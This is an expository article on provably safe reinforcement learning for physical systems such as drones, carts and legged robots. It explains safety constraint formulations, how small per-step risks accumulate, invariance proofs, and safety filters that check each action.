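# Provably safe reinforcement learning in physical systems: what the guarantees cover and what deployment still requires

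## What provable safety means for a controller that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually learns to choose those that score well. Researchers have applied it to legged robots, robot arms, drones, cars and power systems. Provably safe reinforcement learning adds a mathematical proof that the controller will never enter a forbidden condition, provided that certain assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), uses the name only for methods whose proof covers training as well as later operation. Of the 620 papers found in the survey's search, 47 qualified.

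*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) uses a delivery drone as its running example, and the same drone can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the drone's position and speed and the positions of other aircraft. An *action* is a command, such as "fly north". Each action leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, a number that might be large for delivering the package and slightly negative for every step spent in the air. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, and it is often a neural network. Training proceeds in *episodes*, runs of limited length that each begin from a fresh starting state.

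Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A crash enters this sum as one more number. If the designer makes that number very negative, the policy will tend to avoid crashes, but nothing in the formula forbids them.

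### Why trial and error is dangerous on a machine

The program has to try an action to find out its effect. A bad try in a simulator wastes a little computing time. On a robot arm, exceeding the torque limit once can damage the hardware irreversibly, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

Most projects therefore train the controller in a simulator or on recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results, groups policies by whether they move from the simulator to the robot unchanged, get limited further training on the robot, or are developed without a simulator. Running a simulation-trained policy on the physical machine is called *sim-to-real transfer*. Training in simulation first keeps the most error-prone part of learning off the machine. But every simulator simplifies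 the real world, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists the resulting mismatch among the most pressing problems in robotics.

The mismatch between simulator and robot can make a good simulated policy worse when it continues training on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The algorithms studied learn to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Because that estimate comes from the simulator, it rates some actions too highly on the real robot. The next update favours those actions, the robot drifts into states it has seen even less of, and the estimate gets worse again. The team stabilised training, mainly by keeping old data in the training mix and updating the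 policy less often than the estimate. But they measured reward, and a robot can still hit something while its reward steadily improves.

A learned controller can still be unsafe after training. For their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues trained five standard algorithms to balance a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Without a safety mechanism, the algorithms kept violating the safety limits after their learning had levelled off. A policy can have a high expected score and still occasionally fail disastrously, and learned policies are known to perform poorly in states unlike those they trained on.

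### The safe set and the dynamics model

A safety claim requires a defined *safe set*, which contains the states that meet every safety requirement. For the drone, these are the positions clear of buildings and other aircraft. The system must also be able to stay in this set. A car driving towards a wall at motorway speed from five metres away has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent the crash.

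Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, identify what they call potentially unsafe states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. Their method adds every state in which each available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state, then repeats the step with the larger collection until nothing more is added. The remaining states form an *invariant set*, meaning that from each of them some available action is certain to keep the system in the set. A short induction over steps proves that a controller that starts in this set and takes only such actions never reaches an unsafe state.

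The hard part is knowing which states can follow which, as described by the *dynamics model*, a mathematical description of how the system moves. For a quadrotor, the model consists of equations linking thrust and tilt to acceleration, and a disturbance bound, which is the largest difference assumed possible between the predicted and real motion, for example in a strong gust. The degree of safety that can be achieved depends largely on how much of this model the designer knows.

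### Three degrees of safety

Krasowski and colleagues classify safe reinforcement learning methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. The weakest methods treat safety as a *soft* objective. The designer subtracts reward for dangerous behaviour or limits the expected total safety cost of an episode, which tolerates individual violations as long as the average stays low. These methods need no model in advance because the policy learns what is dangerous from experience, which includes taking unsafe actions. The reward may also omit an important detail, or the policy may learn to behave safely but ignore its task. Krasowski and colleagues consider soft methods useful where an unsafe action causes no major damage. They also report that most research on safe reinforcement learning is of this kind, so the word "safe" in a paper's title or a product description implies little by itself about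 what is guaranteed.

A *probabilistic guarantee* is a proof that the probability of a safety violation stays below a stated limit as long as the assumptions hold. It requires a probabilistic model, or enough data to build one, and often a conservative starting region known to be safe. It suits systems whose errors have no firm bounds. Sensors, for example, fail rarely but sometimes catastrophically. Ignoring these failures is too optimistic, but a controller that had to allow for one at every moment would have no safe action.

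What a stated probability guarantees depends on the event and the period it covers. Koenighofer and colleagues accept an action if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps is at most $\varepsilon$. They fix the number of steps because almost any small risk becomes a certainty over unlimited time. But the check does not count risks already taken. In one of their examples, the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1, which permits a particular risky action at most once. Their check would allow that action at every step, so a controller could pass each check and still exceed the overall limit.

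A *hard guarantee* is a proof that no violation occurs as long as the assumptions hold. It requires the most prior knowledge: a dynamics model whose predicted range of behaviour contains everything the real system does (*conformance*), disturbances that stay within known bounds, measurements accurate to within known noise, and a safe starting state. The model can be rough if its disturbance bounds are wide enough, but bounds that are even slightly too narrow invalidate the proof, however precise the model is. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning does not apply where no conformant model exists.

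More recent work has not removed that condition. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 100% safety on a unicycle and on a looping manoeuvre by a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state. Its guarantee, however, requires either explicit equations of motion without randomness or a simulator through which the algorithm can compute derivatives. It adds that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Xiong and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that a learner that starts with no knowledge of which actions are safe cannot achieve zero violations, though its violations can become rarer as it learns.

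A hard safety requirement may come with only a probabilistic guarantee that it will be met. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires the safety cost to stay under its limit at every step. But the algorithm estimates that cost from noisy measurements, so the theorem guarantees this only with probability $1-p$. The theorem also assumes that some safe behaviour and all the states that can follow each action are known in advance.

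Stricter safety limits can also reduce performance. When Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone in wind, the version allowed no risk flew the long way around a building and ended with a lower reward. Versions allowed a 3% or 5% risk took a shorter path between the buildings and learned faster than both the zero-risk version and a drone with no protection.

### If these assumptions hold, this never happens

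Every guarantee in this field is conditional. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes the pattern as

$$P \rightarrow [\alpha]\,Q$$

which means: if $P$ is true at the start, then $Q$ is true after every possible run of the system $\alpha$. For a learning controller, $P$ might be "the machine starts inside the invariant set" and $Q$ "the machine is in the safe set". The system $\alpha$ is the whole loop of policy, safety mechanism and physical motion, with every disturbance the bound allows.

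Platzer's worked example proves that a bouncing ball dropped from height $H$ stays between the ground and $H$. The proof assumes that gravity pulls downwards and that the ball starts at rest, since a ball thrown upwards from $H$ would go higher. To keep the algebra simple, it also assumes that each bounce returns the ball at its full speed. Real balls lose speed when they bounce, so the theorem is correct but strictly applies to none of them. A real ball dropped from $H$ does stay below $H$, but this proof does not establish that. Other assumptions are harder to spot because they are in the equations of motion, inside $\alpha$, rather than to the left of the arrow.

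A guarantee involves a mathematical model, a computer program and a machine, and the proof is about the model. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that any definitive statement about a system's safety is a statement about a model of it. He quotes the mathematician Solomon Golomb, who said "you will never strike oil by drilling through the map". Platzer makes the same point by noting that renaming the bouncing-ball file to "car" and proving it safe again does not make any car safer.

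The program is separate from the rule it implements because proofs about motion use real numbers of unlimited precision, and processors round them. Rounding or a coding error can make the program deviate from the rule that the proof covers. Some tools narrow this gap considerably by generating machine code along with a proof that it preserves the verified rule. Even then, as Lee observes, a program is only a model of what the chip will do, and heat or a stray particle can make the chip do something else.

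A physical machine has friction, wear and sensors, and it operates around people who may not behave as the specification assumes. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a safety mechanism can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot make the camera recognise an obstacle. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the mechanism will not stop the drone from flying into it.

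### Where researchers call such guarantees crucial

Krasowski and colleagues name autonomous driving, robots working alongside people, and energy grids as settings where failures are disastrous and must be avoided at all costs, during training as much as in service. Shi and colleagues list the corresponding failures as a crash, a single bad movement that damages a robot, and a blackout. Good behaviour before or after such a failure does not undo it.

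It is less clear whether an absolute guarantee is attainable in these settings. A drone cannot rule out a collision if another aircraft behaves erratically enough, so Koenighofer and colleagues consider a low, stated risk acceptable in such cases. Krasowski and colleagues describe another approach, common in practice, which they call legal or passive safety, where a violation that others make inevitable does not count against the controller. Both are defensible, but the first allows a small probability of violation and the second excludes some violations from the guarantee. Someone could still be injured under either, and an assessor should at least know which one a proof relies on.

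The practical record was also short when the survey appeared. Of its 47 papers, six report experiments on physical machines, and many of the others rely on simulators. Someone who has to judge a real system will therefore find much of the argument outside the proof, and will need answers to roughly these questions:

1. What must never happen, and does the requirement apply to every step or only on average?
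2. What checks each action, and what does the machine do when an action fails the check?
3. What did the designers have to know before the machine made its first trial, and how did they come to know it?
4. Does the model's range of predictions contain everything the machine and its surroundings actually do?
5. Do the sensors, the computer and the code deliver what the proof assumes, and do they deliver it in time?
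6. What happened when someone tested the guarantee on a real robot?
7. What keeps the learned controllers already in service safe, if not a proof?
8. How much operation without failure would it take to support the claimed level of safety?
9. Which standards and laws apply, who approves the system, and who monitors it afterwards?
10. After all of this, what has nobody yet shown?

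## Stating the requirement for every step

A requirement such as "the arm must not hit anyone" must be written as a formula before anyone can prove that a controller meets it. Several formulas may seem to express the same requirement but permit very different behaviour. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. The differences that matter most to someone building or judging a machine are between a limit on the average, a limit on the chance of any violation, and a limit on every step.

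### Three formulas

Let the *safety cost* $c(s_t,a_t)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it is to take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and let an episode have $T$ steps. An *average constraint* limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le B$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the ways the episode might unfold and $B$ is the budget. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the episode contains any violation:

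$$\Pr\left(s_t \in S \text{ for every } t\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $S$ is the safe set and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability. A *per-step constraint* applies to each step separately, in every episode:

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le d \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $d$ is the highest cost acceptable at any one step.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 per step and an episode has ten steps, nine with cost 0 and one with cost 1. The total cost is 1, exactly the budget of 10 × 0.1, so the episode meets the limit on average even though one step exceeded it by 0.9. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by summing only the excesses, $\max(c_t-d,\,0)$, which gives 0.9 here. Steps within the limit add zero to that sum, so they cannot offset the violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) gives a starker example, in which the cost is −1 in odd-numbered episodes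 and +1 in even-numbered ones, and any positive cost is a violation. After 100 episodes the total cost is zero, although half of the episodes broke the limit.

Discounting can also hide a violation, because the usual average constraint multiplies later costs by powers of $\gamma$, as the reward formula does. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 decisions a second, a crash ten seconds into the episode counts for less than a hundredth of a crash at the start.

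Some papers set a limit at every step but apply it to the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$. This is much weaker than limiting the actual cost at every step, though the two look similar. If one episode in ten crashes at step five with a cost of 1, and the others have no cost at that step, the expected cost is 0.1, which satisfies a limit of 0.1. A reader of a paper on "instantaneous" constraints should check whether the limit applies to the expected cost.

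As Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a suitable cost can make an average constraint imply a chance constraint, but the two are not equivalent. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. Keeping that number below 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of a violation below 1%. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low average. A robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 100 steps in one episode out of 100 has a 1% chance of violation but averages one unsafe step per episode. A robot that clips the zone for a single step in every episode has the same average and is certain to violate. With this 0-or-1 cost, all three formulas agree only when the tolerance is zero.

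### How small risks add up

A violation probability of one in a million per step sounds negligible. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour, and if the steps are independent the probability of at least one violation in that hour is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{180{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.18} \approx 0.1647$$

or about 16%. Over an eight-hour shift it is about 76%.

Real steps are rarely independent, and the per-step figure alone only places the hourly risk between one in a million and 18%. The risk is lowest if a single cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor, leads to violations at every step of the hour or at none, and highest if no hour contains more than one violation.

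Many safety checks instead bound the risk of the next step given the current state. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) call this a stagewise constraint in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*. A controller that takes the full one-in-a-million risk at every step while it is still safe does reach a 16% risk per hour, because the probabilities of surviving each step then multiply even if the steps are not independent. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) warns of the same effect for controllers that look only an instant ahead.

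Over unlimited time, a constant risk of violation at each step makes an eventual violation certain. Cordiano and colleagues show that a chance constraint over unlimited time is achievable only if the probability of a first violation at step $t$ shrinks towards zero fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay within $\delta$. That can happen when the disturbances fade as the system settles. A delivery robot meets new pedestrians every day, so its disturbances don't fade, and its requirement should specify a period, such as an hour or a mission.

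### Dividing a risk budget among the steps

Designers often work in the other direction, from a tolerated risk for the whole episode to a limit for each step. Let $A_t$ be the event that step $t$ violates the requirement. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr\left(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_T\right) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(A_t)$$

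If the designer ensures $\Pr(A_t)\le\delta_t$ at every step and chooses allowances $\delta_t$ that sum to no more than $\delta$, the whole episode stays within $\delta$. The events $A_t$ need not be independent. The simplest choice is to give every step an equal share, $\delta_t=\delta/T$. With $\delta$ set to 1% and 50 decisions a second for an hour, each step's allowance is about one in 18 million.

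Giving every step an equal share of the risk budget can waste some of it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, illustrate this with a racing car whose probability of hitting the wall must be at most 0.1% per race. Cutting the corner saves time but driving close to the wall on a straight does not, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes the risk at the corner. Optimising the shares takes extra computation, which is why *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) keeps one of its allowances equal across steps, even though this makes the method more cautious.

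Researchers disagree somewhat about how cautious the summing rule itself is. In the best case, where a violation at one step rules out violations at all others, the true risk equals the full budget $\delta$. In the worst case, where all $T$ steps fail together or not at all, the true risk is only $\delta/T$. Ono and colleagues think most practical problems lie near the best case, and calculate that a 1% budget yields a true risk of about 0.99% if the steps are independent. But in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) simulated a robot that followed a path with about a hundred checkpoints and had a true collision probability of about 1%. Adding the risks at the checkpoints gave an estimate of 23%, and treating them as independent gave 20%.

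The spacing of the steps probably explains most of this. A robot that has drifted into a wall at one step is very likely still there 20 milliseconds later, so the sum counts that one drift many times. Collisions with different obstacles a minute apart are much less closely related. Janson and colleagues prove that, for a fixed path in their setting, the sum grows without limit as the steps get closer together, so every path eventually fails the test. The sum still errs on the safe side, provided no collision happens between steps. Janson and colleagues' own method simulates whole runs and counts the collisions.

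The controller can also manage the risk budget while it runs. The method in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) subtracts the risk of each action from the budget and adds a small fixed allowance at every step. When too little budget is left to plan with, it switches immediately to a contingency plan that reaches a safe set within the remaining budget. This fixes the flaw in the drone check described earlier, which did not count the risks already taken.

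### The case for a limit on every step

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. A drone that has broken apart in a crash can't do this, and Wachi and colleagues note that the assumption fails in many practical applications because a machine cannot recover on its own after a catastrophe. An average constraint nevertheless allows later good behaviour to offset a crash.

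A chance constraint does not allow this kind of balancing, but it creates a different problem, which Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. Once a policy meets the required probability of safety, the constraint does not require safety in the remaining runs, so the optimal policy will take actions that lead to failure in those runs if they have a lower cost. Their smallest example has two actions. One has no cost and always ends unsafely, and the other has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. If the requirement is 25% safety, the lowest-cost policy picks each action with equal probability, so half of its runs are certain to fail.

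Schmid and colleagues remove the incentive by counting only the cost of safe runs, since the battery charge left in a quadcopter doesn't matter if it has crashed. In the same example, safety can then reach 50% without increasing the cost of safe runs. They consider the usual formulation reasonable when a violation is reversible, such as an office reaching 26 °C instead of 23 °C on a summer afternoon, but unsuitable for an airliner, because its fuel bill is irrelevant if it crashes.

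The case for a per-step requirement is stronger when the policy learns on the physical machine. A chance constraint that allows a 1% probability of violation per episode permits about 100 episodes with a violation in a training run of 10,000. Wachi and colleagues also observe that algorithms built on average constraints usually aim to reach the required safety level by the end of training, while those built on per-step constraints typically try to maintain it throughout.

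Even a guarantee that covers training may hold only with some probability or on average. Mestres and colleagues prove that if their algorithm starts from a safe policy, every later policy is likely to satisfy the constraint, up to an error that depends on the quality of the algorithm's estimates. This result is useful for the humanoid robot and small drone they worked with, but it does not guarantee what happens in any particular episode.

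For these reasons, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call per-step constraints essential for tasks such as autonomous driving and robot manipulation. They also rank these constraints among the hardest to satisfy. The information a learner needs in advance to satisfy them is a separate topic.

### The case for weaker requirements

Some harms, such as motor overheating, do accumulate. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found that squared torque and joint speed, averaged over the gait, determine the temperatures at which a walking robot's motors settle. A strict torque limit at every step would forbid a short jump that barely warms the motor, but could allow a moderate effort that overheats it within the hour.

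Overheating can severely limit how long a robot can operate. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot carrying a 3 kg load shut down after about 7 minutes under an ordinary learned policy. It walked for more than 27 minutes once training included motor temperatures and a reward for keeping them down. The reward encourages lower temperatures, but there is no proof that the motors will stay within a safe limit.

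Energy is similar. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy before the next charging station than its battery holds. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) limits the average speed of a legged robot's feet while they touch the ground. The feet should be nearly motionless during contact, but some movement is unavoidable on a slippery floor.

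Heat and energy are weaker counterexamples than they seem, though, because a running total can become a per-step condition. Wachi and colleagues start with the budget, $\eta_1=B$, subtract each cost as it occurs, $\eta_{t+1}=\eta_t-c_t$, and require $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. The total then stays within $B$ in every episode, which is a stronger guarantee than an average constraint gives. For the car, the remaining charge becomes part of the state. For the walking robot, the designer would limit motor temperature and leave torque free to vary. Wear fits this treatment less well because there is often no particular amount at which a bearing becomes unsafe, so an average constraint seems the natural choice for it.

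Strict limits can also make a task impossible. Ono and colleagues point out that zero risk is often unattainable, because there is usually some chance that a gust or error will push the vehicle out of the permitted region. If no violations are allowed, such a vehicle may never take off.

Rigidly enforced constraints can also prevent learning. *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024) reports that simulated legged robots failed completely to learn when training enforced every constraint rigidly. The paper attributes this to a lack of room for exploration, and suggests that an untrained robot always violates some constraint at first. The result concerns training in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody, and does not show that a trained robot would be unable to respect the constraints.

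The same machine can have both per-step and average constraints. A warehouse robot, for example, can have a per-step constraint on its distance from people and an average constraint on tyre wear. A reviewer should ask which type the designers applied to each hazard.

### Collisions that others force

No controller can meet the requirement "no collision, ever" on a public road, because even a car stopped at a red light can be hit from behind. Designers therefore often settle for *legal* or *passive* safety, which allows violations that others make inevitable. Krasowski and colleagues cite proofs of this kind for autonomous driving (Pek and colleagues, 2020) and for robots (Bouraine and colleagues, 2012).

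The change adds an assumption about other people to the left of the arrow in Platzer's pattern. The guarantee becomes "if everyone else keeps to these rules, the machine causes no collision". A car might have to keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. A robot in a corridor might have to be stationary before anyone walking at normal speed could reach it. A controller can check either condition at each step, before it acts, by testing whether a stopping manoeuvre is still available.

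A collision with a cyclist may be inevitable in the last half second but easily avoidable three seconds earlier, if the car slows down when the cyclist wobbles. A usable definition of "inevitable" therefore has to fix the point from which the controller is judged and list what other road users may do. If the list leaves out a child running into the road, the proof does not cover that case, however often it happens. Legal safety is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but the number of people hurt also depends on how often others break the assumed rules, which has to be observed.

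### From a hazard to a test

A per-step condition is most useful when a computer can evaluate it from measurements in every control cycle. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) does this for a two-legged robot by subtracting the maximum contact force, torque and joint speed from their measured values. Any positive difference is a violation. For collisions, Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual condition, which is that a distance must never fall below a safety margin.

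A fixed margin does not take account of the robot's speed. For a mobile robot approaching a stationary person, a better condition is

$$x \ge v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}+m$$

where $x$ is the distance to the person, $v$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the delay before the brakes act, $b$ the deceleration they reliably achieve, and $m$ an allowance for measurement error. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 1.4 metres. If the person may walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it needs about 1.8 metres more, since stopping takes 1.1 seconds.

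An engineer can measure or challenge the value of every symbol in this condition. A tester can replay a log, compute the spare distance at each step and report the smallest value. If a wet floor halves $b$, the engineer can use the new value to work out how much slower the robot has to drive.

Some hazards depend on a sequence of states. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a period exceeds a limit, which no label on a single state can capture. Adding recent speeds to the state would solve that case but make the state larger and the proof harder. The paper instead labels whole and partial trajectories as safe or unsafe and derives a probabilistic guarantee from them.

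Other hazards have no formula. "Do not frighten the patient" is a sensible requirement for a care robot, but fear has no agreed measure to compare with a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls such constraints implicit, meaning that the designer has to train a function on examples of which states and actions are acceptable. A safety filter can still use this function, but no proof covers its mistakes about real patients. The designer can test for those mistakes, estimate how often they occur, and keep a person nearby who can stop the robot.

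## Choosing a filter that checks each action

An engineer can use a stopping-distance condition to judge whether a state is acceptable, but a controller has to choose actions. A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action and changes any it cannot certify as safe. Filters differ in how they change an action, what model they need and how complex a machine they can handle.

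A cart moving at 2 m/s towards an obstacle 0.6 m away can illustrate all of them. Its brakes can decelerate it at up to 4 m/s², and its controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s. The policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s².

### Why the next state is not enough

During that step the cart would travel

$$2 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.205 \text{ m}$$

and end up 0.395 m from the obstacle. A filter that examined only the next state would accept the action, because the cart has not hit anything. But the cart would then be moving at 2.1 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 2.1²/(2 × 4) ≈ 0.55 m. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s.

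The filter therefore has to add the two distances. They come to about 0.76 m, more than the 0.6 m available, so it refuses the action. In general, let $x$ be the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the proposed acceleration, which is negative for braking. As long as the cart is still moving at the end of the step, the filter accepts $a$ if

$$0.1v + 0.005a + \frac{(v+0.1a)^2}{8} \le x$$

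The first two terms give the distance covered during the step, and the fraction gives the stopping distance afterwards. Full braking passes the test because it stops the cart within 0.5 m.

The cart stops in half a second, so the filter needs to look only about that far ahead. For other machines, the filter must look further ahead. Koenighofer and colleagues show that one move by their delivery drone can make a collision unavoidable several steps later, if the wind then blows the wrong way at each step.

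### The invariance proof

Let $K$ be an invariant set inside the safe set, meaning that from every state in $K$, at least one available action keeps the machine in $K$ under every disturbance within the assumed bound. The filter allows a proposed action only if it keeps the machine in $K$ under every such disturbance, and otherwise replaces it with one that does.

The proof is by induction. The machine starts in $K$, by assumption. If it is in $K$ at step $t$, then at least one action is certain to keep it there. The filter executes such an action, so the machine is still in $K$ at step $t+1$. The machine is therefore in $K$ at every step, and every state in $K$ is safe.

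For the cart, $K$ contains every state with $x \ge v^2/8$, meaning that the cart can still stop in time. One step of full braking cuts the speed to $v-0.4$ and uses up $0.1v-0.02$ metres. The remaining distance is then at least

$$\frac{v^2}{8} - 0.1v + 0.02 = \frac{(v-0.4)^2}{8}$$

which is exactly the stopping distance at the new speed. If the cart was moving at less than 0.4 m/s, it simply stops during the step. Full braking therefore always keeps the cart in $K$, as the proof requires.

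The argument holds for any policy, even an untrained or random one, so a filter can protect a machine from the first step of training. It does rely on the model, and it no longer applies to the real cart if the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s². It also covers only the end of each step. That is enough for the cart, which cannot pass through the obstacle and come back within a step, but a filter for a robot arm may have to check the whole motion.

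A filter does not need an explicit description of $K$. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) uses a *backup controller*, which simply brings the robot to a safe stop. At each step, the filter plans one step of the intended motion followed by a complete stop, and checks that this plan avoids everywhere the obstacles could be in the meantime. If it does, the robot carries out the first step and keeps the stopping manoeuvre in reserve. Otherwise, the robot carries out the stopping manoeuvre saved from the last successful check. A robot that starts at a standstill therefore always has a verified way to stop.

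### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues group filters by how they change actions. *Replacement* discards an unsafe action and executes a certified one, either chosen by a backup controller or drawn at random from the safe actions. The cart's backup controller brakes at 4 m/s². After one step the cart is 0.42 m from the obstacle and moving at 1.6 m/s, so it can stop in 0.32 m, with 0.1 m to spare.

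*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the one proposed. For the cart, this means finding where the two sides of the acceptance condition are equal:

$$a^2 + 44a + 80 = 0$$

The relevant solution is $a \approx -1.9$, so the cart brakes at about 1.9 m/s². This is the gentlest braking the filter can certify. The cart ends the step 0.41 m from the obstacle at 1.81 m/s and needs all of that distance to stop, so only full braking is acceptable in the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left very few safe actions. They recommend having a backup controller ready because small rounding errors could then leave the projection with no solution.

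*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. The cart's policy could then only brake, at between about 1.9 and 4 m/s². If the policy selects from a fixed list, such as braking at 4, 3, 2 or 1 m/s², coasting or accelerating, the mask leaves only braking at 4, 3 or 2 m/s² and scales up the probabilities of those three actions so that they sum to one.

Masking is harder when actions vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of actions to fit the safe range. If the cart's motor can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s², this maps the range from −4 to 2 onto −4 to −1.9, so a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² becomes braking at 2.25 m/s². With several motors, the safe combinations of actions may form an irregular shape. The published version handles only box-shaped safe sets with the same centre as the full range, and even the cart's safe range is off-centre.

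The choice of filter also affects the training data. Projection turns every unsafe proposal into an action on the edge of the safe range, so the data contain too many of these borderline actions. A fixed backup likewise makes the backup action too common, whereas random replacement spreads the substitutes over all the safe actions. Masking avoids this distortion, but the filter has to find a reasonably large set of safe actions at every step. A backup controller has to find only one safe action, so replacement may be the only feasible option when time is short.

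### How a filter finds the safe actions

Stopping distances are enough for a cart on a straight track. For more complicated machines, the filter needs a general method for finding actions that keep the system in an invariant set.

A *discrete shield* uses a model with a finite number of states. Koenighofer and colleagues divide the drone's map into cells and treat the wind as an opponent that can cause any outcome the model allows. In one cell the drone can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into a building either way, so the cell is dangerous. An algorithm finds the invariant set by working backwards from the unsafe cells, as Xiong and colleagues do. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the drone in that set.

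For an absolute guarantee, this model must list every possible transition but does not need their probabilities. Computing time is proportional to the size of the model, and each added variable multiplies that size. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Krasowski and colleagues consider the method suitable only for small discrete models, but Koenighofer and colleagues later reported shields for environments with billions of states. For a continuous machine such as the cart, designers must also divide the possible positions and speeds into cells, and the shield must assume the worst position and speed within each cell.

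A *control barrier function* avoids cells. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the invariant set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts an action $a$ if

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)\,a\big) \ge -\kappa\, h(s)$$

where $f$ describes how the state $s$ changes without control, $g$ describes the effect of the action and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The system may approach the edge, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer.

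For the cart, $h=x-v^2/8$ is the distance to spare, currently 0.1 m, and the condition becomes $a \le -4+0.2\kappa$. With $\kappa=10$ per second, the cart must brake at 2 m/s² or more, close to the exact answer of 1.9. With $\kappa=20$ it may coast, but after 0.1 s it would be 0.4 m away and need 0.5 m to stop. The barrier condition assumes that the controller reacts continuously, so a controller that acts every 0.1 s needs a smaller $\kappa$ or an extra margin.

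Because the action enters the barrier condition linearly, a computer can find the nearest safe action efficiently. Finding a valid $h$ is much harder, particularly with moving obstacles, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Simplifying the model can be dangerous. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier function designed as if a simulated point mass could change speed instantly. In those tests, 99.95% of runs were safe with a cautious setting, but no runs were safe with a bolder one.

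A *predictive filter* plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed, and which satisfies every limit and ends in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely. The machine executes only the first action, then the filter plans again. If it finds no solution, the machine continues with the previous plan. If the filter accepts only a standstill as a safe end, its first plan for the cart must cover at least five steps, because stopping from 2 m/s takes 0.5 s. If it accepts any state from which the cart can still stop in time, a shorter plan is enough. A predictive filter on a car could find a way to steer around an obstacle, which a filter that only tests full braking would miss.

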